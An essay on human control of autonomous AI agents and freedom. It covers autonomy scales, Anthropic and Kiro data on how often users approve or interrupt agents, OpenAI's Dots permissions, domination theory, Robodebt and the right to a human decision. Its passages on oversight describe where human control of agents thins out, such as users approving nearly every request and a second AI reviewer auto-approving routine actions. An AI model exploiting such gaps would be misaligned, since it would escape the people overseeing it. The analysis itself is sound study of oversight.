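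They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a strong reason to have people check missile warnings, but it does not establish a general trend. It also involved a faulty warning system, not an agent that writes its own code.

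Anthropic comes closer to a measurement, having had its Claude model score 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. Claude scored each call separately for risk and autonomy, from 1 to 10. Automated health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, one of the higher scores, but 3.2 for autonomy. How much harm an agent could do depends a great deal on its task.

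These figures do not refute Mitchell and colleagues. People may grant agents the most independence where little can go wrong, which would hide any effect of autonomy. The risk scores are also Claude's estimates of how serious the consequences could be, not measurements of how often harm occurred. A proper test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without human control and compare the damage.

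#### A ban or limits

Feng and colleagues give the best published reply, although they too think the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They describe two exceptions. Some information may be so complex that a person who intervenes introduces errors the agent would have avoided. Careful development may also be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent cannot affect the outside world.

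Feng and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that risk rises sharply at the highest level of autonomy. They consider the risks similar for an agent that can earn money entirely by itself and one that needs only a simple approval from its user. A ban on the first agent would leave the second one legal, even if its user approved everything without reading it.

Mitchell and colleagues make a plausible case that less human control means more risk when the task stays the same. That supports limits more than it supports a ban on developing every agent that meets their definition, because the definition could cover an agent confined to a simulation, or even a programming agent whose user approves each command.

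The strength of evidence needed also depends on how burdensome a restriction is. Keeping someone able to stop an agent and review its log usually takes little effort and barely slows the agent, so even modest evidence of risk justifies requiring this when the agent can affect outsiders. Requiring approval at every step is far more burdensome, so it needs evidence about the particular task. Where a single mistake could kill many people, as with the missile warning, the case for a human decision does not depend on any general trend.

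### Classifying a personal agent

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. On December 2, it opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). A dot has its own virtual computer and keeps working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what it can do on its own, review its work and redirect it, and they can pause it at any time.

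A dot, one of OpenAI's AI agents, has different permissions for different actions. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes one that could at first use only its own computer and asked for permission when a task required another tool. Spending money follows a stricter procedure. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase through its new payment service, which is initially available only to US Pro subscribers. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the purchase, for example with a fingerprint.

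Email depends on the user's settings. For apps connected to ChatGPT in general, OpenAI lists options that include always asking, allowing the software to read without asking, and automatically approving low-risk actions. The options vary with the account and the app. If they apply to a dot's email connection, the classification looks like this:

| Action | If the user does nothing | What the user can do | The user's role |
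|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access to a new tool | The dot goes without it | Grant access | In the loop |
| Researching on its own computer | The work continues | Redirect or pause it, and review the results | On the loop |
| Sending email, set to "always ask" | The email stays unsent | Approve it | In the loop |
| Sending email, with low-risk actions allowed | The email goes out if the software rates it low-risk | Change the setting beforehand or pause the dot in time | On the loop |
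| Buying something through ChatGPT Wallet | No purchase takes place | Check the details and approve | In the loop |

On Feng and colleagues' scale, a dot's user is closest to an approver, but can also give feedback and change the dot's direction, as a consultant can. On Mitchell and colleagues' list of levels, however, a dot would count as fully autonomous because it can write and test code. It is not fully autonomous in the strict sense, because its user can pause it and change what it may do.

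That control has gaps, because a user who is asleep cannot pause a dot before it sends an email. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also mentions custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. The rules give the user control in advance, but the check adds human control only if a person carries it out.

Other people have less control than the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot helps rearrange shifts at a volunteer event. The organizer can pause it, but a volunteer who gets an impossible shift can only complain to the organizer. A classification based on the user's permissions leaves that volunteer out.

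It may also go out of date quickly. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that companies were holding back agents that could buy things autonomously. Steele quotes OpenAI's expectation that users will eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on amount, category or period. Users would then have anticipatory control instead of approving each purchase, even if OpenAI left the underlying model unchanged.

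### How often people approve or interrupt

Permissions show what users can do, but not what they do. The most detailed figures published in 2026 come from programming agents, whose users are often experts and can undo many mistakes, so the figures may not apply to personal agents.

Anthropic found that people change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, many users who stop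 approving each action are still supervising the agent. The figures do not show whether they interrupt when it matters.

The agent also stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses return control to the user, but only when the software detects that it needs help.

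Anthropic's figures for other companies' agents are broader and less certain. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", which is a looser standard than requiring a person to approve the action. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications too, and it could not see any later review in a customer's own systems. Agents that make many calls also count more heavily, so 73% is not the share of agents under human control.

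*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) covers one week of interactive sessions in the command-line version of Amazon's programming agent. The agent stopped to request permission for 15.8% of its tool calls, and users agreed 97.1% of the time, so they withheld approval for fewer than one in 200 of all tool calls. In 13.4% of sessions, approvals were off from the start. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether nearly all the requests were harmless or users had stopped reading them.

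Kiro's developers responded by adding a second AI model as a reviewer. For actions that the user's own rules do not cover, the reviewer approves those it considers routine, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user about the rest. The user therefore no longer approves the routine actions, and can control them only by interrupting the agent or changing its settings, where that is still possible.

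## How to test the argument that full autonomy threatens freedom

A system that nobody can stop, review or adjust may still treat everyone well. Suppose the benefits agency has lost all control of its software, which goes on paying every claimant the right amount on the right day for ten years. Some philosophers would say that the claimants are still unfree, and others that they have lost no freedom, because they have different ideas of what freedom is. Anyone assessing the claim that autonomous systems threaten freedom has to know which idea the speaker is using and whose freedom is supposed to be in danger.

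### Three ideas of freedom

Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) contrasted freedom from interference with self-government. Philip Pettit has since developed freedom from domination as a rival to both. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) compares the three and applies them to AI.

Negative liberty, Berlin's term for freedom from interference, is the ability to "act unobstructed by others". The affected person is the most likely to lose it to an AI system. If the agency's software takes money from a claimant's bank account, she can no longer use it as she had planned. But she would be just as obstructed if an official had taken the money. On this view, a machine's autonomy matters only through its results, so software that pays everyone correctly for ten years has not reduced anyone's freedom.

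Self-government, which Berlin called positive liberty, means being one's own master. People can lack it even when nobody stands in their way, for instance if they can't control their impulses. A fully autonomous system could reduce a user's self-government if she hands over so many decisions that little of her life is her own doing. It could reduce an affected person's self-government by manipulating them. It could also reduce the public's self-government, because a public governs itself through laws that it can change.

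Freedom from domination is often called republican liberty, after a tradition that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US party. On Pettit's definition, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere in some of your choices at will and with impunity, even if they never do. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. The master could start tomorrow, so the slave will probably take care to keep him happy. Interference can also occur without domination, as when an alcoholic is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. Here too the affected person has the most at stake. If a fully autonomous system dominates people, the claimants were not free even during the ten good years.

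*Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, uses this idea to criticize Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism". Zuboff treats the loss of freedom as a consequence of unchecked corporate power, in which people lose freedom when companies use their data to steer them. Maas replies that living under that power is already a loss of freedom. On Zuboff's view, a company could restore its users' freedom by deciding to behave better, but on Maas's view this would not be enough, because the users would still depend on the company's decision.

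### Self-government and the freedom to delegate

The European Commission's Expert Group relied on the idea of self-government in its 2019 guidelines. Under the principle *Respect for human autonomy*, people who interact with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination" and be able to take part in the democratic process. AI systems should not unjustifiably subordinate, manipulate or herd people, and should leave them meaningful choices. The group concluded that this requires human oversight of AI systems' work.

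That conclusion is premature, because the principle does not specify whose oversight it means. An employee who monitors the benefits software gives the agency more control over it, but the woman in hospital gains no more control over her own life unless the employee listens to her.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) offer a fuller argument in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*. They hold that other people's respect is part of a person's autonomy, not just something that helps develop it. Treating a capable adult as incapable of running her life therefore wrongs her, even if the decisions made for her are good.

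Laitinen and Sahlgren think a machine can neither literally respect nor disrespect anyone, because it is not a moral agent and has no duties. Its inability to respect people therefore does not by itself rule out full autonomy. Designers, users and other responsible people have the duty to make sure an AI system meets the standards for how it ought to be. The builders of a fully autonomous system could meet that duty at launch, but they could not continue to meet it, because no one could correct the system if it started to manipulate people in a way that nobody foresaw.

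How seriously full autonomy threatens freedom depends on what the system decides. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who contrasts limits on religious freedom with having to stop at a red light. The light interferes with the driver but barely affects her self-government. So, in terms of freedom, an unattended system that controls traffic lights is much easier to defend than one that decides who receives an income.

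The argument is harder to apply to a user who delegates freely. Someone who lets an AI agent handle her bills and travel may have more time for what she cares about. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) accept in *Autonomy by Design* that giving up autonomy in one task often increases a person's autonomy overall. A programmer who forgets how to write some code unaided may have lost nothing that matters if she produces better code with help.

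They worry more about people who lose the ability to make judgements, or whose values shift without their noticing. In one experiment they cite, students gave good feedback on each other's work with help from an AI tool, but did significantly worse once the researchers took it away. Financial professionals in another study reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to work without it. AI systems also tend to lack clear warning signs of failure, so users may not notice when they should take a decision back. The studies did not test full delegation, since the people in them still made the final decision. Full delegation may well erode skills faster, because it gives people even less practice.

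In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) considers the extreme case of an AI that is far more capable than people and always acts in their interests. Krook compares humanity's position to that of an adult under a conservatorship, whose guardian makes the important decisions, and argues that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. Krook points out that American slaveholders defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy.

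Slaves and people under a guardian cannot end the arrangement when they choose, but a user who can cancel her agent tomorrow still governs herself through it. The comparison overlooks this important difference. In reply, Krook predicts that institutions will come to prefer the machines' decisions and resist human ones, so that taking a decision back will stop being practical. This prediction rightly suggests checking whether the user could still manage without the agent, and whether her bank, employer or government would let her.

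The public can delegate decisions too, although Bhorat argues in *The Right To Be Free From Automation* that automated decisions move deliberation further away from ordinary people, who need practice in it to be good citizens. Bhorat wants people to have the last word on decisions that materially affect them. A parliament that passes a benefit rule and has software apply it is still governing, just as it is when clerks apply the rule, but it stops governing once it can no longer repeal the rule. In the example of the lost software, voters could elect a new government that promised higher payments, and the software would keep paying the old amounts. Full autonomy then reduces the public's freedom even though the software treats every claimant well.

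### The domination argument, step by step

The argument from domination aims to show that each affected person is unfree, whatever happens to the public. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are free only if those with power over them have to answer to them for how they use it.
2. Answering requires someone who can hear a challenge and change the outcome.
3. A fully autonomous system has no such person.
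4. Therefore people subject to a fully autonomous system are unfree, even when it treats them well.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them needs some repair.

#### Does unused power make people unfree?

Anyone who thinks of freedom as non-interference will reject the first premise. Hamilton names Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer as defenders of this view. They can accept that a master's power is dangerous and still hold that a slave's freedom depends on how likely the master is to use it, so a slave whose master is certain never to interfere has lost no freedom.

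Republicans answer that people change their behavior to suit those who have power over them. Maas describes a wife in a patriarchal society who cannot plan to see her friends because her husband may withdraw his permission at any time. Hamilton gives a milder example, a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. He has changed his behavior because of what an advertising system might do, even though no one has stopped him from doing anything.

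This answer is more convincing about a moody husband than about a machine with fixed rules. A claimant who knows exactly when the software will pay her, and that nobody can alter it, can plan her year with confidence. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022), which Hamilton discusses at length, builds on this point to argue that algorithms can reduce domination, because they have no will of their own, leave officials no discretion to abuse, and don't get moody or hungry.

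A fixed rule protects the claimant from a clerk's moods, but not from whoever writes the rule. Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge this. They write that if a bank uses an algorithm to grant loans, citizens need enough influence over the bank's officials to challenge its decisions, or the algorithm will pass on its creators' will. They conclude that automation could reduce domination "under the right conditions", and Hamilton agrees.

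#### Who is the master?

Maas accuses the developers and deployers of algorithms of domination, since it would be odd to accuse the algorithms themselves if they have no will. In health care or public administration, developers and deployers hold power over everyone who depends on their systems. The people affected can rarely challenge that power, partly because opaque systems make it hard to establish who is responsible, and partly because social inequalities already leave some of them with little influence.

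This is a better account of who dominates whom, but it weakens the link with machine autonomy. Most of Hamilton's examples are social media companies, whose executives closely control their systems. Hamilton cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejected changes to Facebook's algorithm that might have limited inflammatory posts. Americans who fear TikTok worry that its owner could adjust what they see. In both cases, users have almost no control, and giving the company's staff another chance to approve the system's decisions would not change that.

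If full autonomy strictly means that nobody can alter the benefits software, then nobody can interfere with claimants at will, so nobody dominates them under Pettit's definition. A defender of the argument can reply that the agency dominated its claimants when it launched software it could not take back, just as a jailer dominates a prisoner by locking the cell and throwing away the key. That seems right, but it means the wrong was the decision to launch. The remedy therefore has to come before launch, for instance through a rule that nobody may deploy a system without a way to correct it.

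#### Does the answer have to come from a person?

The second premise assumes that only a person can hear a challenge. Sparks and Jayaram think a citizen could appeal "to another automated system or to a human authority". If the woman sent her hospital letter to a second program that recognized the document and restored her payment within a minute, she would have challenged the outcome and changed it more quickly than most officials could have.

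An automated appeal can correct a rule that the software has misapplied. It is less use to someone who objects to the rule itself, say because it ignores people who care for a sick relative. For that she needs someone who can change both programs and has a reason to listen to her. So people must be able to change the rule, but they need not handle every appeal. (Some philosophers think that dignity entitles her to have a person consider her reasons in any case, which is a separate argument.)

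Having a person make the decision doesn't help either if that person can't explain it. *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes the case of Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her severely disabled son Mikhail to move into her apartment. The manager of the complex screened him with a company's software, which reported a disqualifying criminal record without any details. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but the manager accepted the result and turned him away. The manager could not have told Arroyo what her son was supposed to have done, so she had nothing to dispute.

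Human officials dominate people too, as this case suggests, so the absence of a person cannot define domination. Maas treats domination as a matter of degree. It depends on how much someone needs what the powerful party controls, how far that party's power extends and how hard it is to hold to account. A spiteful clerk may be worse for one claimant than any program, but software can reach every claimant in the country on the same night, and nobody can shame it or persuade it to make an exception. The argument counts against both, and comparing them fairly means determining which arrangement leaves people with more power to object.

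#### Do courts and appeals supply what is missing?

The third premise is true by definition if "fully autonomous" is meant strictly, but few systems are that autonomous. With any other system, a tribunal, court or complaints office may have the power to put things right. If one does, the premise is false for that system, and the conclusion does not follow.

Maas explains why such a power can be enough even when people seldom use it. A rider who lets her horse choose the path is still in control if she could turn it when it went the wrong way. An appeal can provide the same kind of control, provided that it can change the decision. The New Daily (2026) reports that when people seek a review of decisions by some newer Australian government systems, the reviewer can order another assessment, after which the system decides again, but cannot change the decision directly.

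People can sometimes also escape a power by leaving. Hamilton considers the objection that people can delete their social media accounts, and replies that avoiding data-gathering companies altogether would mean disconnecting almost entirely from the internet. Maas thinks this reply is even stronger for public services, because someone who lives on benefits cannot switch to another state. This also limits the defense that people delegate freely, because the claimant never chose the agency's software.

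With these repairs, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that people are unfree when others can impose a system on them and neither they nor anyone acting for them can get its rules and results changed. Full autonomy in the strict sense guarantees this, unless someone outside the system can still undo what it does. But people can also be unfree in this way when humans control the system at every stage, as has happened in Australia.

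### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated debt-recovery program that became known as Robodebt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how it worked. The software spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period to get an assumed income for each fortnight. It compared that with the income the person had reported when claiming benefits. If the two differed, the person had to explain the gap, and if she did not, the government decided she owed it money.

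Averaging misstates the fortnightly income of anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 in each, so she appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight for six months.

The government interfered with people by any definition when it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in this way from about 433,000 of them and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000. Its recovery methods included reducing people's later benefits, keeping their tax refunds and taking money from their bank accounts.

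The legal consequences have lasted longer than the scheme:

- **2020:** The government reduced all the debts based on averaging to zero, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologized in June, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).
- **June 2021:** In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy declared that debts based only on averaged tax data were invalid, called the affair "a shameful chapter" and approved a settlement of about A$112 million.
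- **July 2023:** A Royal Commission, which is Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, published its report. Its verdict was "neither fair nor legal", words that the government repeated in its own response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.
- **June 2026:** Justice Beach set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

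As of October 2026, people who chose a fixed sum could expect payment by March 2027, and payments to those who asked for an individual assessment would start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

#### The missing staff or the unlawful rule?

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summed up the Royal Commission's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The commission found that people had no meaningful role in calculating the debts and notifying those who supposedly owed them, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the commission also called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

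The court's declaration suggests that the debts were invalid because of poor evidence, not automation. A debt was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, with no other evidence that the person's income was steady. None of the conditions mentions automation, and an official who did the same calculation by hand would have made an equally invalid decision. The Australian Academy of the Humanities likewise notes that staff following the same procedure could have made the same mistakes. They would have made them more slowly, and perhaps in a way that was easier to contest.

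People chose the rule despite warnings that it might be unlawful. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging was consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By March the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that one official intentionally misled the department's staff during preparation of the proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

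The system also remained under human control. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission as noting that once programmers had coded the rules, the rules stayed in force until people changed them. Ministers could have had them changed at any time during the four years. The commission thought it was clear by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair, cruel and probably illegal, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

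People who received the letters had little power to force a change. According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the letters did not explain the basis of the debt, so people could not tell whether it was wrong. UNSW Allens Hub (2023) told the inquiry that there was no functional appeals process. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal did hear cases and repeatedly rejected averaging, but the government kept using it on everyone else. When criticism grew, the minister responsible at the time tried to discourage it by using information about benefit recipients in the media, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

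This closely fits Maas's account of domination. Ministers and senior officials could interfere in the lives of people who depended on them, and for years they did so with impunity. The main wrongs were the unlawful rule and the power to keep it in force after tribunals had rejected it. Removing staff made the harm much larger, because it allowed the government to pursue hundreds of thousands of people and left no one to notice when a particular debt made no sense. Staff would have protected many people if they had the authority to ask for payslips and cancel debts, but almost nobody if the department had told them to accept the average.

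The settlement also shows which losses of freedom the law will compensate. People who answered a Robodebt letter with their real income details, and then owed a debt calculated from those details, get nothing from the new settlement. Justice Beach considered this fair because the government never raised an unlawful debt against them. On a republican view, they were still subject to the same unaccountable power as everyone else. Money can compensate people for what that power took from them, but ending the power requires changes to institutions.

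### Would putting a person back help?

The Robodebt question works as a general test. The question is whether the complaint about freedom would disappear if a competent official, with enough time and the authority to refuse, had to approve every decision while everything else, including the rule, the data and the organization, stayed the same. If it would, the problem was the lack of such an official. If it would not, the affected people need something else, perhaps in addition to the official.

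| What affected people lack | Would an official in each case supply it? | What else may help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to consider facts the software ignores | Yes | Notice before the decision takes effect |
| A lawful and fair rule | No, if the official has to apply the same rule | A court, parliament or regulator that can change it for everyone |
| Enough information to object | Only if the official has it and shares it | Access to the data and the calculation |
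| Protection from a deployer who can change the rules at will | No, because the official works for the deployer | Outside approval of changes and independent audits |
| A way to correct the system itself | Only partly, because the official can just block single outputs | Someone with the power to revise it or switch it off |

The case of the woman in hospital easily passes the test. An official who read her letter would not have stopped her payment, so she needed a person, or at least a quick appeal that accepts medical evidence. Robodebt passes only in part. Officials could have caught many false debts, but the others needed a ruling that bound the government in every case, and claimants got one only after a class action. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, sees a similar gap in later reforms, which protect individual rights better but do little about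 the deeper causes of harm from automated welfare decisions.

The test can also run in the other direction, keeping the automation but giving everyone affected advance notice, a clear account of the calculation, and a prompt appeal to a body that can reverse the result and strike down the rule. If they would then have as much power to object as they would before a good official, freedom from domination does not require a person in every decision. The benefits agency could then let its software propose and carry out suspensions, as long as a claimant who objects keeps her payment until that body has ruled on her appeal.

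## How to test the case for a right to a human decision

A quick appeal to a second program might protect a benefits claimant from domination, but some philosophers think she is still entitled to have a person decide. The easiest way to test that claim is to imagine a case in which nothing else has gone wrong. A claimant forgets an appointment, and the rule for missed appointments is lawful. The agency's software notifies her, explains the rule, and suspends her payment, as a careful official would have done. If she still has a complaint, it must be that no person made the decision.

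Many governments seem to think such a complaint can be justified. According to *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference abstract, bodies with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed the right, including the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States. But their proposals differ in form, and an argument for one form may not support another.

### Three forms of the right

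- **Contesting a machine decision:** the software decides first, and a person who can change the result reviews it if the affected person asks.
- **Opting out:** the affected person can have a human decide instead of the software. A White House blueprint proposed this in 2022, "where appropriate", as Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024).
- **Barring machines:** only a person may make certain decisions, whatever the affected person would prefer. An example is the right to a human judge in Farooqui's *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (2026).

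If the agency lets claimants appeal suspensions, someone who never appeals gets no human decision. If it lets them opt out of automated decisions, a person decides only for those who know about the option and use it. A ban on automated decisions guarantees everyone a human decision, including people who would prefer to have software decide.

A right to contest a decision does not necessarily include a right to have a person make the new decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that people have always reviewed human decisions, but that an AI able to make decisions might also be able to review them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) considers the possibility that, under European data protection law, someone could contest an automated decision and receive a new one made without human involvement. Anyone who claims a right to a human decision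 therefore has to explain why the reviewer must be a person.

Supporters of the right also have to say what counts as a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), a thorough critique of the idea, the University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq argues that the right would be empty if human involvement in designing the system were enough, so it must require a person's judgement after the system has dealt with the particular case. He considers only decisions by the state, such as those on benefits, bail and parole.

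### Dignity and the weight of a decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), defends the right without relying on machine error. Her argument concerns grave decisions, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people in front of them. A judge owes a defendant justice and respect, and a doctor owes a patient care.
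2. Those duties include *recognition respect*, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. It means the respect that people deserve simply as human moral agents, without having to earn it.
3. In a grave decision, showing this respect requires someone to understand what the decision will do to this person's life, endorse it as their own and communicate it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
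4. An AI system cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.
5. So a defendant whom an AI sentences does not get the respect she deserves, even if every expert agrees with the sentence.

A judge who only reads out the software's sentence does not bear the weight of the decision either, because reporting a decision is different from endorsing it. Susienka thinks judges who hand over their decisions to software also damage their own dignity, because they stop using the capacities that make them responsible agents.

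Huq doubts that dignity can support a right without a fuller theory that defines the term. One survey found five uses of the word in US Supreme Court opinions. Huq also questions the assumption that humans treat people with more respect than machines do. In a busy court or welfare office, an official may judge someone in minutes, dislike them or expose their failings to strangers. Some users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be a habit that our children will not share.

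These objections show that human decisions can be degrading, but they don't refute Susienka's argument, which is about what a judge owes a defendant, not which process feels more comfortable. A judge who rushes through a sentence without thinking about the defendant also fails her standard. Her argument therefore supports a right to an *attentive* human decision, which is much harder to provide than an official's signature on a form. According to an abstract for an Oxford talk, listed by OxTalks, a right to a human decision may give us "considerably more than we bargained for".

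The fourth step might fail if a future AI became conscious. Susienka replies that people would still have to ask whether they should pass their duties to an agent outside the relationship. A doctor has obligations to a patient that a stranger does not, however wise the stranger is.

#### Being treated as an individual

Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, such as those who share their postcode. Huq answers that software can use facts about the individual, and that human judgement relies on generalizations too.

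Predicting what someone will do is still different from establishing what she did. Huq illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on the screen's actual color. The owner, who is out and knows only the 90% figure, lacks such evidence, even if both correctly believe that the screen is blue. Huq accepts that evidence like the friend's may be necessary for blaming or deterring people, but not for making predictions, which is what most government tools do.

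This objection is therefore a good reason not to convict someone just because people like her are usually guilty. It is not a general reason to prefer human decisions, because a person can also rely on the nine-tenths figure, and software can also examine the screen.

### Reasons, given and received

An affected person may want to give reasons as well as receive them. *Responsibility and automated decision making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes an automated system that cannot confirm whether an applicant is a student. Unless the system collects this information, the applicant cannot get it considered. Software that can read a letter partly solves this problem, but only if someone has authorized it to act on the contents.

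Receiving reasons is harder to automate. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, considers AI tools that would replace human judges, and asks four questions about the explanations for their decisions:

- **Does an explanation exist?** The developer may keep it secret, or even the developer may not understand the system.
- **Can the affected person understand it?** A technical account of a machine-learning model is little help to most people.
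- **Does it justify the decision?** One program learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. The snow explains its answers but is not a good reason for them.
- **Did the justification lead to the decision?** A program might reach a result from statistical patterns, then write a sound legal argument that played no part in reaching it.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would drop the last question. He thinks an AI judge is acceptable in principle if expert lawyers find its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Tasioulas calls such after-the-fact reasons "fool's gold" because the person has no assurance that the law determined the result.

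Human judges can also fail this test. They may decide on instinct and find the legal argument later, and Huq doubts that people's minds are any more transparent than machines. So Tasioulas's standard is best understood as one a judge can meet and should try to meet, not as a description of what every judge does.

*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) gives a different explanation of why opaque systems can wrong people. It argues that decision-makers owe *duties of consideration* to the people they decide about. Some of these duties concern evidence, and the paper discusses accuracy, ignored evidence and evidence that it would be wrong to use. For example, if the benefits agency can't tell whether its software ignored a hospital letter or penalized someone for her neighborhood, it can't know that it gave her case proper consideration. Other duties concern how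 the decision-maker moves from the evidence to a decision.

This argument is a stronger objection to opacity than to automation. A simple program that applies published rules might satisfy many of the duties, while an official who defers to an opaque score might violate them. The demand for explanations may also have exceptions. Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity erodes personal autonomy but argues that a lack of explanation can sometimes be justified.

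#### Huq's case against human review

Huq objects to the demand that the state give reasons. He argues that the state often acts without giving any, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that machine decisions do have reasons behind them, which their designers supplied in advance.

The first objection shows that people have no general right to reasons, but they could still have a right to them when the state imprisons them or cuts off their income. The second objection is less convincing. The designers' reasons may explain why the software ignores hospital letters in general, but they can't address a claimant's argument that her letter should have made a difference.

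Huq's objection to letting people *give* reasons is stronger. It starts with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious employee looked into it. Huq then imagines an Elizabeth Taylor, whom the software has correctly refused. She can appeal too, and she may fool the reviewer into giving her help that someone else needs more. Huq's later Psyche essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, adds that wealthier families would probably be quicker to challenge a computer-predicted exam grade, so appeals could widen existing inequalities.

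Huq also cites studies in which people who overrode a statistical tool made its predictions less accurate. But how much harm human review does depends on how inaccurate the machine is. In the same essay, Huq reports that Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud was wrong in about 85% of the 40,195 cases it flagged. When people worked with the system, the error rate was still very high, at about 44% of fraud findings, but those falsely accused by the automated system would have been better off with human involvement.

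The underlying disagreement is about what Catherine Taylor can claim. Huq thinks that a mistake alone does not wrong her, because every system makes some, and asks whether the system as a whole was flawed. A defender of the right thinks she has a claim to proper consideration of her own case, even if the system performs well on average.

### Responsibility when nobody is to blame

People usually deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it. A system that learns from data may do something its developer could not predict and its deployer did not choose. Blaming the machine would be pointless, since it cannot feel guilt or make amends. The injured person may then have nobody she can fairly blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow raised the same problem for autonomous weapons in 2007.

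The responsibility gap is often narrower than it looks. An agency that knowingly uses an unpredictable system on people who depend on it can deserve blame for taking the risk. The law can also make the agency pay compensation without proof that anyone was at fault. In the Robodebt case, responsibility could be traced to officials because they had chosen the rule the software applied.

Adding a person doesn't necessarily close the gap either. Susienka quotes a 2019 report in which the legal scholar Karen Yeung warns that people who supervise AI systems can become "moral crumple zones". They take the blame for failures despite having only partial control, much as part of a car crumples to protect the rest. A right to a human decision helps only if the person deciding has enough control to deserve the responsibility.

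#### Answering for a correct decision

Tasioulas means a different kind of responsibility, one that matters even when nothing goes wrong. A human judge commits to following the law and to a particular decision as the right way to apply it, and can then answer to the defendant for that decision. Software makes no such commitment. Its designers and deployers can answer for the system in general, but none of them has judged the defendant's case.

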